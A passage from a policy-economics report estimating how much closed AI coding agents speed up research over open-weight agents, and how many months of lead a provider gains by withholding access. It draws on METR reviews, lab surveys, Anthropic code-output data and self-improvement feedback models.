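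uplift = (1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 1.34

The two answers therefore don't agree. They would match if the exponents were about 0.41 for researchers' labour and 0.59 for computing power. OpenAI's staff may consider computing power scarcer than Greenblatt does, or they may not have compared the two trades carefully.

The meaning of the figures depends on what the researchers expected to use instead. Neither *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* nor Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) mentions a stated alternative, and respondents may have made different assumptions about this.

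| Imagined alternative | What 1.34 to 1.67 measures | Use for estimating marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No agents at all | Researcher uplift | An upper limit, because open-weight agents are better than nothing |
| Slightly older closed agents | The gain from the newest models alone | Too low if open-weight agents are weaker than the older closed ones |
| The best open-weight agents | Marginal uplift itself | Direct |

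The respondents have also never had to make the trade. Losing agents for three months would interrupt projects that depend on them, while a laboratory that never had agents would have organised its work differently. OpenAI's researchers can use the company's newest internal models, which a recipient could not buy.

In a separate poll, OpenAI asked a clearer question by naming the alternative. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. But a 2024 model is far weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI could ask the same question with K3.1 Pro in place of the 2024 model, and the answer would bear directly on how much researchers lose through refusal.

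### Anthropic's figures and an outside check

Anthropic's staff have reported far larger gains. The median was about 4 times in March 2026, compared with no AI. By October, staff who used its strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, twice as high as they had with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers come from informal polls in the chat service Slack, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

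METR saw the polls during its review of Anthropic and judged them very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, part of a February risk report, for its sample size and for the granularity and framing of its questions.

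Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", and the figure for August 2026 was 26%. Leading means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision. If 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work without taking up any of the researchers' time, they would get through 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as much work. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because supervision takes time. The index can't be converted into a speed-up without knowing what share of working time the 26% represents, how much time Claude saves on the other tasks, and how much time supervision takes.

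The company has also given several estimates of its overall speedup, which have risen quickly. In April, it described the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the August document was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company later estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and its estimate in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7.

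METR's review supersedes these. Between 12 August and 29 October, a small team looked at Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

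Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, and AI performance on such tasks may improve faster than on research in general. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

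Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

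METR's figure is still a useful check on the polls. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, that corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.6, close to Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5, which he derived from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code. With the same exponent, a true uplift of 12 would speed up research by a factor of 3.9, about double what METR found. The exponent would have to be about 0.2 for a 12-fold uplift to produce a speed-up of only 1.7. More likely, the polls are much too high, although the newest models may not yet have had time to show their full effect.

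### What the closed-agent figures leave out

METR's trials and the staff polls compare work done with AI to work done without it, and METR's review of Anthropic compares the company with its own past. None of them includes researchers working with open-weight agents. Those agents have improved too, so a laboratory using them would have gained some of the speed that Anthropic has gained since 2025.

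METR's figure also comes from agents that a recipient could not buy. Anthropic trained several unreleased models between July and October, and METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes data from models like these. thezvi notes that the acceleration is hard to see in the public models alone.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* shows that paying customers want the strongest models. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to large reasoning models per business user grew 3.5-fold, while requests of all kinds grew 1.4-fold. But those customers were choosing among OpenAI's own models, and request counts don't measure what users gained.

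*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's models, which comes closer to what a provider needs, but its defect rates measure quality rather than how much research people finish.

Teams that have lost access to a model could provide better evidence. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude in September 2025, which must have forced some engineers to change tools. If those companies maintain public code, someone could compare their output before and after the ban with that of similar companies that kept Claude. Engineers who evaded the ban would make the effect look smaller, and new open-weight models released in the same months would complicate the comparison.

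In August 2026, OpenAI restricted the use of Astra for security reasons, which created an accidental experiment. The number of chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, and researchers moved enough work to other models to make up about 85% of the drop. OpenAI reported where the chips went, but not whether researchers achieved less with the weaker models.

For now, the past success rates of OpenAI's agents can stand in for those of an open-weight agent. Agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 percentage points in the seven months to October, or about 3.3 points a month. At that rate, an agent four to six months behind would succeed on about 26% to 33% of the tasks, compared with 46% for the current one. Under the simple model above, uplift is 1.19 to 1.30 with the older agent and 1.56 with the current one, so marginal uplift, the ratio of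 the two, is about 1.2 to 1.3.

This is the most direct estimate the published figures allow, but it applies only to tasks of two to four hours that researchers already hand to agents. It assumes a steady rise and an unchanged mix of tasks, although OpenAI suspects that the mix has changed. It also assumes that an open-weight agent several months behind behaves like OpenAI's own agent several months ago. If such tasks take up half of a researcher's week with the older agent, and the choice of agent doesn't affect the other half, marginal uplift across the whole week falls to about 1.1 (arithmetic).

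### The missing trial

A better estimate requires a trial that randomly assigns researchers to use a closed or an open-weight agent. Developers should be more willing to join it than METR's trials, because nobody would have to work without an agent.

Researchers who run several agents at once can't easily switch agents from task to task, so the draw should assign periods of time instead. An eight-week trial could have four two-week periods, two with each agent, in random order. Each researcher would then serve as their own comparison. The trial would have the following parts:

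- The closed agent and the best open-weight agent, each in the best harness available to the recipient, with versions fixed for the whole trial.
- A few practice days at the start of each period, which don't count towards the result.
- The same budget of chips for experiments in both conditions, because otherwise an agent that runs more experiments could look better simply by spending more.
- A list of planned pieces of work, written before each draw, with senior colleagues scoring the finished work without knowing which agent produced it.

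The outcome would be the value of the work completed in each period. Lines of code and merged changes would be poor substitutes, for the reasons METR and Epoch give. Time per task could be a second measure, to allow comparison with METR's earlier results.

METR's follow-up gives a rough idea of how many people the trial needs. The interval for its 47 new developers was 24 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 6.1 points if it is a 95% interval. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the standard error has to be no more than the effect divided by 2.8. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so:

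researchers needed = 47 × (6.1 × 2.8 ÷ time saving in points)²

| True marginal uplift | Time saving | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | about 600 |
| 1.11 | 10% | about 140 |
| 1.2 | 17% | about 50 |
| 1.3 | 23% | about 25 |

This assumes that the new trial would be as noisy as METR's and that each person would contribute a similar amount of data. Two-week periods could be noisier than single tasks, so researchers should run a pilot to measure the noise before choosing a sample size. A trial of 50 people could detect a large marginal uplift but would probably miss one of 1.05, so a provider shouldn't treat a null result as proof that there is no difference.

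A sample of 140 researchers would cost roughly $4 million to $13 million. The low figure assumes each researcher earns $50 an hour for 320 hours and uses closed agents on 20 working days at $600 a day. The high figure assumes $150 an hour and $2,400 a day. Neither includes the cost of chips for experiments or for running the open-weight model. A laboratory that already employs the researchers wouldn't need to pay them again.

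Several things could still bias the result. Researchers would probably recognise which agent they had, and those who expect the open-weight one to be worse might give up on it sooner. The testers could hide the model's name by putting both models in one harness, but then both might lack their best tools. Some people would use a closed agent during the open-weight periods anyway, which would shrink the measured difference. Usage logs on work computers would catch some of this use. People on the same team also share code, so work done with one agent could help a colleague using the other. Having everyone on a team use the same agent at the same time would fix this, but the study would need more people.

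Most developers have also had more practice with Claude Code or Codex than with open-weight agents. A few days of practice can't make up for a year of habit, so the trial might measure familiarity as well as capability. A recipient that lost access to closed agents would adapt over months, so its long-term slowdown could be smaller than the one measured in a short trial. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether better agents lead to better research ideas.

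The choice of participants could matter as much as the trial's design. Open-source developers are easy to recruit, but AI researchers spend more of their time on experiments and judgement. A laboratory in the recipient's position would be a better place to run the trial, but it would have to send unpublished work to a foreign company while its researchers used closed agents. Researchers at a university with its own chips might be a workable compromise.

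K3.1 Pro came out 100 days after K3, so even a perfect trial with eight weeks of work and a few weeks of recruitment and grading could finish after both agents it compared had been replaced. To keep the estimate current, the testers could also give participants a short set of fixed tasks during the trial, then repeat only those tasks with each new pair of agents.

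## Turning the gap into months of lead

Until someone runs that trial, a provider has to estimate marginal uplift from figures that companies published for other purposes. The most useful is Anthropic's count of code written per person, which covers three consecutive quarters and so gives some idea of how much more people produced as their agents improved. Converting this count into months of lead takes several steps, and some of the assumptions change the answer a lot.

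### From code output to researcher uplift

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean 8 times as much research. In July, Kwa worked out what it would mean under a standard economic assumption. His formula is:

U = M^b

M is the factor by which code output has risen, b is the share of researchers' time that went into coding before AI, and U is researcher uplift. Kwa sets b at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asks find reasonable, so U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

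The formula comes from the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use to model output that depends on two inputs. Research output is the amount of code raised to the power b, multiplied by the amount of everything else (thinking, writing, experiments, communication) raised to the power 1 − b. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with any of the other work, so only the code term changes. With b at 0.5, each doubling of code raises research output by 41%.

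Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa tried a more general function in which this can vary, through a parameter σ called the elasticity of substitution. At a low σ, code and other work are useful only together, like left and right shoes. At a high σ, one can largely replace the other, like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. With M at 8, the uplift hardly changes:

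| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

This is because an eightfold rise in code can come about in different ways. If code and other work are useful only together, researchers who get faster at coding spend the time they save on other things. To produce 8 times the code in 17% of their time, they must write 23 times as much per hour. If code can replace other work, they spend most of the day coding and need to write only about 5 times as much per hour. The total gain is about the same in both cases because the larger speed-up applies to a much smaller part of the job.

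For values of σ near 1, the effect on uplift is approximately:

change in ln U ≈ b(1 − b) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The bracketed term is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's value of 8. The choice of σ matters more at smaller values of M, and this affects the comparison between quarters below.

### Why 2.83 may be too high

Kwa's central estimate, which he calls "sketchy", is that AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same job, which would cut the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. He also thinks AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Adjusting for that alone lowers the uplift to 2.33–2.66, and adjusting for code length as well lowers it to 1.84–2.08.

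Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of 2 in the increase in code output. Output was already 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. He has heard that Anthropic's newer models aren't much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later rise should be real.

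The count also includes code that nobody would have written by hand, such as a project's entire statistical analysis redone for a single check. Some researchers may also write more code because doing it with agents is fun. Kwa suspects this problem grows as agents improve, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

His colleague Nate Rush objects to basing such a strong conclusion on one metric. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Under Kwa's formula, that would mean an uplift of only about 1.6.

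The formula's estimate could also be too low, because it assumes AI speeds up only coding. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. There is some sign of this at OpenAI. Several teams there that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

### Applying the formula to the lag

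Nobody has published code output for a laboratory that uses open-weight agents, so Anthropic's own past has to stand in for the fallback. The uplift column is arithmetic with b at 0.5:

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 | 2.41 |
| April to June 2026 | 8.0 | 2.83 |

If open-weight agents now help researchers as much as closed agents did one quarter earlier, closed agents have a marginal uplift of 2.83 / 2.41, or 1.17. If open-weight agents are two quarters behind, the uplift is 2.83 / 1.58, or 1.79. Lag estimates for late 2026 centre on four to six months, so the true lag should be between one and two quarters, and closer to two.

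Raising marginal uplift to the power 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent on labour, gives the research speed-up s. The last step turns s into months:

lead gained in a year = 12 × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

With access, the recipient would do 12 months of research in a year. Without it, the recipient does 12 / s months' worth, and the shortfall is added to the provider's lead. These months are measured at the pace that closed agents allow. Measuring them at the recipient's slower pace without access gives almost the same result when s is close to 1, but at s = 1.38 it gives 4.5 months instead of 3.3.

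| Step (all arithmetic) | One quarter behind | Two quarters behind |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal uplift | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Research speed-up | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Lead gained by a year of effective refusal | 1.0 month | 3.3 months |

Even a recipient with no AI tools would lose only about 5.2 months a year by this method, because an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77. A provider that expects refusal to set a rival back more than that must think the exponent is higher than 0.55, that the agents are much better than Anthropic's were in mid-2026, or that the effect builds on itself.

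### Why the date matters less than the lag

Anthropic's figures stop in June 2026, and its agents have improved since. This is less of a problem than it seems. If code output doubles every d months, then someone using agents that are L months old produces 2^(L ÷ d) times less code, whatever the date. The marginal uplift is therefore:

marginal uplift = 2^(b × L ÷ d)

If code output is 8 times the baseline with closed agents and 4 times with open ones, the marginal uplift is 1.41. It is also 1.41 if the figures are 80 and 40. Rising headline figures from the closed companies therefore don't show that refusal sets the recipient back more than before, unless the lag is also growing or the doubling time is shrinking.

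Anthropic's staff had models that customers could not yet buy, so a recipient with access would have produced less code than they did. Correcting for this means moving both sides back by the same number of months, which, by the same result, leaves the ratio unchanged as long as growth is steady.

Growth was uneven, though. Code per person rose 2.3-fold from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then 1.4-fold from the first quarter to the second. A one-quarter lag therefore gives 2.5 months of lead in the first period but 1.0 month in the second. The table shows the lead gained per year at two growth rates, with the average over both quarters in the last column.

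| Lag | Doubling every 6.5 months (latest quarter) | Doubling every 3.6 months (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 8 months | 2.5 | 4.2 |

If the lag is four to six months, a year of effective refusal therefore gains 1.3 to 3.3 months, and somewhat over 2 months is a reasonable working figure.

### Checking against what researchers would trade

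OpenAI's survey of what research staff would trade for their agents gives a separate estimate that doesn't involve counting code. Under Greenblatt's exponents, losing 30% of computing power would slow research by a factor of 1.17 (0.7^−0.45), and losing 40% of the headcount would slow it by a factor of 1.32 (0.6^−0.55). Over a year, speed-ups of those sizes are worth 1.8 and 2.9 months of lead, both within the range from Anthropic's code.

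The agreement is only meaningful if the respondents imagined falling back on something like today's open-weight agents, and OpenAI's question about "frontier" agents can be read that way. If they imagined having no agents at all, a refused recipient would lose only part of this benefit. Splitting the benefit in the same proportions as Anthropic's code figures would leave 0.3 to 0.5 months of lead if open agents are one quarter behind, and 1.0 to 1.7 months if they are two quarters behind.

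There is some reason to doubt the no-agents reading, because it makes the total benefit of agents at OpenAI surprisingly small compared with METR's finding at Anthropic, where AI alone seems to have raised the pace of progress about 1.7-fold. But OpenAI's staff may really gain less, or they may not have taken a hypothetical question very seriously.

The success rates of OpenAI's agents give a lower estimate. They imply a marginal uplift of 1.2 to 1.3 on tasks that researchers already delegate, and about 1.1 over a whole working week. The same conversion turns an uplift of 1.1 to 1.3 into 0.6 to 1.6 months a year.

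### How far the answer moves

The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the lead gained per year. The baseline is the unsmoothed calculation for one and two quarters.

| Assumption changed | One quarter behind | Two quarters behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Coding took 70% of it | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Exponent on labour is 0.33 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
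| Exponent on labour is 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Code and other work complement each other (σ = 0.5) | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Code can replace other work (σ = 2) | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Code is 1.83 times as wordy in every quarter | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Code is 1.83 times as wordy in the latest quarter only | −1.0 | 1.7 |
| A quarter of the recipient's researchers evade the ban | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Half of them do | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Closed agents also speed up other work 1.3-fold, and open ones don't | 1.8 | 3.9 |

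Wordiness has no effect if it inflates every quarter equally, because it cancels out when one uplift is divided by another, but a sudden increase matters a great deal. If code became 1.38 times as wordy in the latest quarter, that alone would explain the rise from 5.8 to 8. If it became 1.83 times as wordy, the older agents would look better than the newer ones, which is what the negative number means. The one-quarter estimate is therefore fragile, while the two-quarter estimate would disappear only if code had become 3.2 times as wordy in six months.

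Low-value code is a more worrying problem than wordiness because it probably doesn't cancel out when quarters are compared. As coding gets easier, people are tempted to build more things they don't need, so the latest quarter should contain the largest share of them. If Rush is right that the real increase by mid-2026 was about 2.5-fold, and the 2.5-fold increase recorded for late 2025 was mostly useful code, then two more quarters of better agents added almost nothing.

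Kwa's finding that uplift is insensitive to σ doesn't fully carry over to the comparison either. It holds at 8, but at 2.5 the uplift is 1.72 if σ is 0.5 and 1.45 if σ is 2. A smaller uplift for the fallback means a larger marginal uplift for closed agents, so the lead changes with σ even though the 2.83 uplift barely does.

Spending suggests that Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 is on the high side. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that if a company divides its budget efficiently, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the exponent near 0.33. That estimate dates from 2024 and covers the development of particular models, so it may not describe a whole research programme in 2026. To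 learn more, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### One company's data, and unequal use

All the code figures come from Anthropic's measurements of itself. The 8 is a mean, so a few very heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, and Kwa notes that if the gains were concentrated in non-research jobs, research would have sped up less than his formula implies.

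OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, doesn't obviously show the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which matters to providers that plan around Anthropic's figures. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is loose because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ.

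The calculation also assumes that better models caused all of the rise in Anthropic's code. Some of the rise must have come from people learning to use agents, running more of them at once and reorganising their work. Researchers with open-weight agents can do the same. If better models caused only half of the growth, measured in doublings, the lead gained per year falls from 1.0 to 0.5 months for a one-quarter lag and from 3.3 to 1.8 months for a two-quarter lag.

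Use of agents has changed fast enough for this to matter. Infobae reports that in October each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

Heavy use takes a lot of chips, however, so refusal could set a recipient back more than the formula implies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A recipient that must run K3.1 Pro on its own limited chips may be unable to give each researcher as many agents as Anthropic's staff had, even if the model is just as good. A Chinese laboratory with experienced engineers and plenty of chips would then lose less than the calculation suggests, and a middle power with few chips would lose more.

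### What happens if refusal lasts for years

Multiplying the annual figure by the length of an agreement may give the wrong total, because the gap may not grow at a constant rate. Research tends to get harder as a field advances, so a laboratory that has fallen behind has easier discoveries left to make, which slows the gap's growth. But if the laboratory uses its own models as agents, falling behind also leaves it with worse agents, which makes the gap grow faster.

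Cunningham and colleagues model this kind of feedback. They ask when AI could keep accelerating its own development without more human researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort (a more efficient algorithm needs less computing to train a model to the same level);
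- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points gained when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, which means roughly a 2.7-fold improvement.

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The number of index points is about 6.5, so the condition is 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, which requires x to be above 0.15. Each extra index point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

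Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' output was not clearly above zero. Spreading the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey over those 16 points gives 9% each (4^(1/16) = 1.09). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that labour is only part of research effort. Applying Greenblatt's exponent lowers the estimate to about 5%.

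These numbers also allow a calculation of how far behind a refused laboratory would eventually fall. With a return to research of 1, a laboratory with s times less research effort ends up with algorithms s times less efficient. If efficiency triples each year, that gap is worth:

12 × ln s ÷ ln 3 months

This comes to 1.0 month at a speed-up of 1.09 and 3.5 months at 1.38. Without feedback, permanent refusal would delay the recipient in total by about as much as the simple formula gives for a single year, and the gap would take more than a year to open fully.

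If the laboratory's own models are its agents, the total has to be divided by 1 − 6.5x. The table shows the eventual gap in months for different values of x:

| Gain in research effort per index point (x) | One quarter behind | Two quarters behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no feedback) | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| 9% | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 13% | 6.2 | 22.5 |
| Above 15% | No limit | No limit |

These figures are arithmetic on an already simplified model, and the larger gaps would take many years to open. But they show that the argument about compounding depends on the size of x. When x is 5%, feedback adds about half to the eventual gap, while at 13% it multiplies the gap more than sixfold. A provider who expects a small advantage to compound into a large one is assuming that x is close to 15% or will be soon.

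Cunningham and colleagues expect x to rise, and Kwa's figures also suggest a rise. If uplift went from 1 to 2.83 over the 16 points, it grew by 6.7% per point. Over the last two quarters of Anthropic's data, it grew by about 8.7% per point, assuming the index rose at Epoch's 14 points a year. Both rates are for researchers and don't yet allow for fixed computing power. However, the 100-fold growth in OpenAI's use of agents suggests that research effort is now rising faster than threefold a year. Unless efficiency is also rising faster, that would lower the return to research and put the bar above 15%.

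This kind of feedback matters most for a Chinese laboratory that builds its own agents. A middle power that downloads its agents gets better ones whenever a foreign company publishes them, no matter how slow its own research is, so the top row best fits its situation.

### If agents learn to do research alone

Kwa's formula treats agents as tools that help researchers produce code. It would no longer apply if agents could choose problems, run experiments and interpret the results without help. Research labour would then depend on how many agents a laboratory could run, and an agent just short of that ability might add much less than one that had it.

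Suppose closed agents pass this threshold and speed up a research programme 4-fold compared with no AI, while open-weight agents still speed it up only 2-fold and take five months to catch up. During those five months, the refused recipient does half the research it could have done with closed agents, and so falls 2.5 months further behind. At the ordinary speed-up for a five-month lag, about 1.27, it would have lost only 1.1 months. These figures are invented, but the loss from passing one threshold can't exceed the five months open agents take to catch up, however strong the closed agents are.

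Those months would, however, contain far more research than months do now. The 2.5 months in the example equal 10 months of work at a laboratory with no AI, while the 1.1 months at today's pace equal about 2. The open agents might also take longer than five months to catch up if refusal slowed their developers too. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even "relatively small gaps in technical skill" between providers could become large gaps in power during an acceleration.

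They also give several reasons why an acceleration might be brief or narrow. Some parts of training have a natural ceiling. If kernels already run at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, agents can at most double their speed. Improvements that are hard to check, such as a new model architecture, may stay slow and hold back the rest. Agents could therefore speed up progress for a while, until further gains depend on the parts they can't improve. They could also get much better at tasks with clear answers, such as optimising code, without improving as much at broader work.

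The evidence is mixed on how near the threshold is. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. One OpenAI researcher told the company that the main idea behind a change to GPT-6.2 Astra was his own, but that it only started working well after Codex suggested a modification. According to Infobae, others at OpenAI said that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close checking before it is scaled up. In the NeurIPS experiment, where agents had to carry out whole projects alone, the original authors rejected both papers.

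Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that benchmarks have misled forecasters because they favour tasks that software can mark right or wrong. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario (a forecast of rapid self-improvement) predicted. The 80% success rate is suitable for studying a threshold, since an agent working alone has nobody to catch its mistakes. It is less useful for estimating marginal uplift, because a researcher who checks the work can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time.

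Forecasts differ just as widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) 8%, that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. If Clark is right, a five-year agreement signed in 2027 would probably still be in force at that point, and an estimate of one to three months a year would no longer apply.

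## Deciding whether to offer or withhold access

If a rival laboratory gains two months of research a year from closed agents, the provider's lead over it shrinks by two months a year. In AI research, the provider therefore loses as much from offering access as the rival gains, and the size of both depends on marginal uplift. When marginal uplift is small, a provider can offer access safely but shouldn't expect much in return. When it is large, the rival might make real concessions to get access, but the access would help it catch up.

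### When a deal is possible

A deal needs access to be worth more to the recipient than its commitment costs, and to cost the provider less than that commitment is worth. Counting everything in months of AI research per year, let:

- m be the research that closed agents add for the recipient;
- b be the recipient's other benefits from access;
- r be the provider's other losses, such as making its model easier to copy;
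- c be the least the recipient would accept for its commitment;
- k be the most the provider would give up for that commitment.

Both sides gain when:

c − b < m < k − r

In a hypothetical case, the recipient wants access worth at least 1.5 months, the provider would give up at most 3, and b and r are zero. Both would accept access worth between 1.5 and 3 months. If full access would be worth too much, the provider can cap use or supply older models. But access can't be worth more than the gap between the provider's agents and the fallback, so if that gap is small, the deal depends on the other benefits.

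Those benefits include gains from everything a country does with agents besides AI research. A bank or hospital that works faster doesn't shorten anyone's lead in AI. But these gains also have to be compared with what open models can provide, and those models already spread AI cheaply through Chinese factories, logistics and robotics, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to handle 95% of business queries eventually. If that is right, closed agents would have an advantage only on the hardest few per cent of queries.

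Closed agents are seldom cheaper than open-weight models. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Kimi K3 averaged $0.95 per task, compared with $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, though a provider could sell access at a discount. Access also saves the recipient from using its own chips, and if the recipient is a rival, the provider should include that saving in m.

A paid service spares the recipient the work of running a model, but the provider can switch it off. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before any foreign person used its Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone (The National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A government that had signed a treaty in return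 for Fable would have lost access that day, even if it had kept its promises.

Prestige is harder to quantify, but China's chip orders hint at how it might value American technology. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China is refusing chips to avoid depending on the United States, it may refuse coding agents for the same reason.

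What a provider loses by granting access depends least on what the recipient gains when the recipient isn't the provider's main rival. A middle power with weak alternatives may gain a lot from closed agents while the provider's lead over its main rival hardly changes.

### Disagreements over the size of the gap

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in a 2026 report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual view that Chinese models trail by six to eight months. He put the new gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. If the lag is three weeks, the method used above for code output implies that access would gain a rival 0.2 to 0.4 months of research a year. Offering access would then do almost no harm, but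 it would also be nearly useless as an inducement.

Even the tests that Moonshot chose to publish don't quite support him. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to a count made the day after the launch (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The timing of the claim matters too, because the lag is shortest when a new open model comes out. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller. K3's lag had doubled by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it.

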